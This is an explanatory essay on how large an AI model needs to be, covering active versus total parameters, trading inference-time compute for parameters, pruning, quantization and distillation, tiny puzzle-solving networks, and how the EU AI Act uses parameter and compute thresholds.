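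Active parameters, the ones a model uses for each token, partly explain the near-tie in August, because reasoning seems to depend more on them than on total parameters. GLM-5.2 has 28 times as many total parameters as Qwen3.8 27B, but only 40 billion are active. The DeepSeek model has 49 billion active parameters, according to *deepseek v4 pro gets refreshed*. Qwen's earlier 27-billion-parameter model was dense, meaning it used all of its parameters for each token. If Qwen3.8 27B is dense too, GLM-5.2 has only 1.5 times as many active parameters, and the DeepSeek model 1.8 times as many.

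The earlier Qwen model is an even clearer example. In *Qwen3.6-27B*, Willison (2026) quotes the company's claim that the model beats its previous flagship on all major coding benchmarks. The flagship has 397 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion per token, so the 27-billion-parameter model does more arithmetic per token despite being smaller overall.

Some models' size is hard to state. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash has 552 billion parameters in its main network, another 196.6 billion in Engram lookup tables, and roughly 14 billion in a module that guesses several tokens ahead to speed up the output. One could reasonably give its size as 552, 749 or 763 billion. It has 8 billion active parameters when it reads the user's text and 16 billion when it writes, because only half of its layers run during reading. DeepSeek says this model beats its larger flagship, V4 Pro, on coding and agent tasks,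 and has been sending V4 Pro's requests to the newer model since September 14. Nobody had independently verified the benchmark results at the launch, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*. The decision to retire V4 Pro is some evidence that DeepSeek believes the results, though it could have done so just to save money.

### Computation in place of parameters

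A model can often get a better answer if it computes for longer before giving one. This is inference-time compute, and most current models have a setting for it. Qwen3.8 27B has the same weights at every setting, but its score doubles between the lowest and the highest:

| Reasoning effort | Index score | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 13.3 |
| low | 16 | 19.7 |
| medium | 18 | 23.3 |
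| xhigh | 20 | 28.8 |

The first six minutes of extra time add six points, and the next nine minutes add only four. Artificial Analysis also limits how much a model may write when its reasoning is off, which could lower the first score a little. DeepSeek reports a similar pattern for V4.1 Flash, whose effort setting runs from 1 to 100. Settings of 60 to 80 reach most of the maximum setting's accuracy with well under half the tokens.

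In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) measured how well extra computation can substitute for more parameters. They gave competition math problems to a model from Google's PaLM 2 family and to another about 14 times larger, which answered directly. The smaller model could use extra computation to revise its own answers, or to produce many candidate solutions while a second network scored the steps and picked the most promising.

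For a fair comparison, the two models should cost the same in total. Training on $D_{\text{train}}$ tokens takes the usual $6ND_{\text{train}}$ operations, and processing $D_{\text{use}}$ tokens during use takes about $2ND_{\text{use}}$. A model $M$ times larger multiplies both costs by $M$. If a developer keeps the small model and spends the difference on longer answers, the computation per answer can grow by a factor of

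$$k = M + 3\,\frac{D_{\text{train}}}{D_{\text{use}}}\,(M-1).$$

With $M = 14$, $k$ is 53 if the model processes as many tokens in use as in training. If it processes a tenth as many in use, $k$ rises to 404, because the savings on training are spread over fewer answers. With very heavy use, $k$ falls toward 14.

Snell and colleagues found that the smaller model, given extra computation, could outperform the larger one on easy and medium problems, especially when use was light compared with training. On the hardest problems, the extra computation helped little and the larger model was better. How well computation can substitute for parameters therefore depends on how hard the problem is for the small model.

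A simple calculation suggests why. If a model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts and a checker recognizes correct solutions, at least one of twenty attempts will succeed about 88% of the time. If the model solves the problem in only 0.1% of its attempts, the figure falls to about 2%. If nobody can check the answers, even the first model gains much less from repeated attempts. Longer reasoning differs from repeated guessing, but it seems to have the same limit.

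Training replaces search at a steadier rate in board games, perhaps because the rules make every position easy to simulate. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained many AlphaZero-style programs to play Hex. A tenfold increase in training computation replaced about a 15-fold increase in search during play.

The smaller model may not be cheaper in ordinary use. At its highest setting, Qwen3.8 27B costs $3.53 and takes 28.8 minutes per task on the index. Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* lists Mistral Large 4, which has 1.05 trillion parameters and scores 26, at $2.06 and 20 minutes per task. These costs depend on what companies charge as well as on the computation. Still, someone who wants cheap answers may need a different model from someone who needs one that fits on a laptop.

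Developers can also build the extra computation into the network. Thinking Machines did this in Inkling 2 Mini, a looped model with 26.4 billion parameters. According to Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, it has 24 layers and runs the middle 12 three times, for a total of 48 layer applications per token. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it a score of 20. Inkling, which the company had released four months earlier with 37 times as many parameters, has a score of 12. Looping alone can't explain a gap that large, since the company presumably improved its training as well, and Inkling was weak for its size.

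### Shrinking a trained network

Engineers can make a finished network much smaller, and they have three common ways of doing it.

The simplest form of pruning deletes the weights closest to zero, trains the rest a little longer to repair the damage, and repeats. When engineers can delete 90% of the weights with little loss, a file of 16-bit weights shrinks about eightfold rather than tenfold, because it must also record which weights are left. That record adds about 0.47 bits per original weight to the 1.6 bits needed for the surviving weights. Ordinary chips may also gain little speed from scattered gaps, so engineers often remove whole neurons or layers instead, which tends to do more damage.

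Quantization keeps every weight but rounds it. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values. If a group of weights uses steps of 0.1, a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2. Each group has its own step size, which the file must also store. In V4.1 Flash, whose experts use 4 bits, these step sizes take up nearly 5% of a 511-gigabyte file. Willison ran a version of Qwen3.6-27B that someone had cut from 55.6 to 16.8 gigabytes, or from about 16 bits per weight to 5, while keeping all 27 billion parameters. Much of the loss may go unnoticed in conversation, but in the experiment with invented biographies, 4-bit rounding removed about two-thirds of the stored knowledge.

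Distillation trains a new, smaller network, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. If a training text begins "The doctor picked up her", it has one next word, perhaps "bag". The teacher gives a probability for every word, such as 30% for "bag", 20% for "phone" and almost nothing for "river". A student that learns to match these probabilities gets far more information from each position than it would from the single word. In a looser form of distillation, the student trains on text that the teacher wrote, as VibeThinker-3B did.

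All three methods start with a large network, which complicates the question of how large a system has to be. The writer Gwern Branwen has pointed out that tenfold reductions are common and hundredfold ones are possible with some loss of accuracy. He guessed that AlphaZero's network could shrink tenfold with no visible effect on its play, and perhaps tenfold again if it searched a move or two further ahead. But he argued that, as far as anyone knew, you had to train the large network first to get the small one. He compared the small network to a virus, which has an extremely compact genome. A compact genome may be fragile, and the apparently useless DNA in larger genomes may have allowed the organisms carrying it to evolve.

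Frankle and Carbin (2019) tested part of this idea in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They trained networks to classify small images, pruned them, and reset the remaining weights to their random values from before training. The pruned networks, often less than a fifth of the original size, then learned as well as the full ones. With new random values, the same small networks learned more slowly and reached lower accuracy. So a small network could learn as well as the full one, but only from lucky starting values, which the researchers had found by training the large network first.

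This supports Branwen for small image networks. Small language models, by contrast, seem to depend on larger ones more for data. A student model can train on a teacher's text without inheriting any of its weights, and people could in principle have written that text, at enormous expense. Better training methods may also reduce the need to train a large model first. Rising density suggests that they have, though distillation makes it hard to know by how much. Branwen's argument does show that "how large must it be?" has two answers: the size of a network that can hold a skill, and the size of the largest network that people had to train on the way to it. For the best small models of 2026, the second is probably much larger.

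### Tiny networks that solve puzzles

Some networks with almost no parameters do well on tests that look hard. One such test is ARC-AGI-1, a predecessor of the puzzle games in ARC-AGI-3. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small colored grids, and the same hidden rule turns the left grid of each pair into the right one. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Many language models with hundreds of billions of parameters once did badly at this.

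In October 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung described the Tiny Recursive Model in *Less is More*. The model has 7 million parameters and two layers. The program holds the puzzle, a current answer and a vector that serves as scratch paper. It runs the network six times to update the scratch vector, then once to update the answer, and repeats this cycle many times. A puzzle can take more than 300 passes through the same two layers. The model solved about 45% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 8% of the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, more than most large language models at the time.

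CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, is about ninety times smaller, with 76,000 parameters. It has no training before it is given a puzzle. For each puzzle, it starts with random weights and adjusts them for about 20 minutes to find the shortest description of the given grids, roughly in the sense of Kolmogorov complexity. A description short enough to capture the rule also produces the missing grid. CompressARC solved 20% of a set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

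General-purpose language models have since far surpassed both results. The Tiny Recursive Model was trained on ARC puzzles and on copies of them with colors swapped and grids rotated. The training data included the example pairs from the test puzzles, but not the answers. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained separate networks for Sudoku and for mazes, and the best design differed between the two tasks. A version without attention solved 87% of hard Sudokus and none of the mazes, while the version with attention solved 75% of the Sudokus and 85% of the mazes.

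CompressARC needs no training on other puzzles, but its designers built a good deal of knowledge about grids into the network's architecture. For instance, it treats all colors alike unless the puzzle distinguishes them. This knowledge wouldn't help with a task such as drafting a contract.

Neither system is generally competent, since each can do only the kind of task its builders prepared it for. But they show that a program may need very few stored numbers to solve a puzzle that takes a person some thought, if it can compute for a long time and somebody has chosen the right structure. So one can't infer much about a system's size or breadth from its score on a single family of problems.

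### A billion parameters in EU law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, so someone has to decide which models are general. Recital 98, in the Act's explanatory preamble, suggests the number of parameters as one sign. It says that a model with at least a billion parameters should be considered significantly general if its developers trained it on a large amount of data by self-supervision (learning to predict parts of the data from other parts).

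A year later, the European Commission published guidelines that use training compute instead. A model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ operations and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. The Commission prefers compute because it combines the number of parameters and the amount of training data in one figure. The Commission describes $10^{23}$ operations as roughly what developers typically use to train a billion-parameter model on a large amount of data.

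By the usual formula of $6ND$, a model with a billion parameters reaches the Commission's threshold of $10^{23}$ operations only after training on about 17 trillion tokens. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, it would use only $1.2\times10^{20}$ operations, less than 1/800 of the threshold. A model trained at that ratio would need about 29 billion parameters to reach it. The largest version of GPT-2, with 1.56 billion parameters, exceeds the recital's figure of one billion, but it would have needed about 11 trillion tokens to reach the Commission's threshold, far more than OpenAI gave it. Few people would now call GPT-2 generally competent, so the newer measure seems better in this case.

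A parameter count doesn't show how long or how well a model was trained. It also doesn't distinguish total from active parameters. A large network built for one narrow task can easily exceed a billion parameters. Measuring compute only partly accounts for differences in training, because it captures the amount of training but not the quality of the data or method. As methods improve, models below a given threshold will be able to do what once required a model above it.

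Compute also doesn't show whether a model is narrow, so the guidelines make exceptions. A model that only transcribes speech isn't general-purpose even if its training took $10^{24}$ operations, and a model below the threshold can still count if it is general.

Both measures also leave out what happens after or outside a model's training. A student model can get much of its ability from a teacher model whose training took far more computation. Qwen3.8 27B has the same parameter count and training history whether it scores 10 or 20, so a regulator would have to test the model as people run it to tell the two cases apart.
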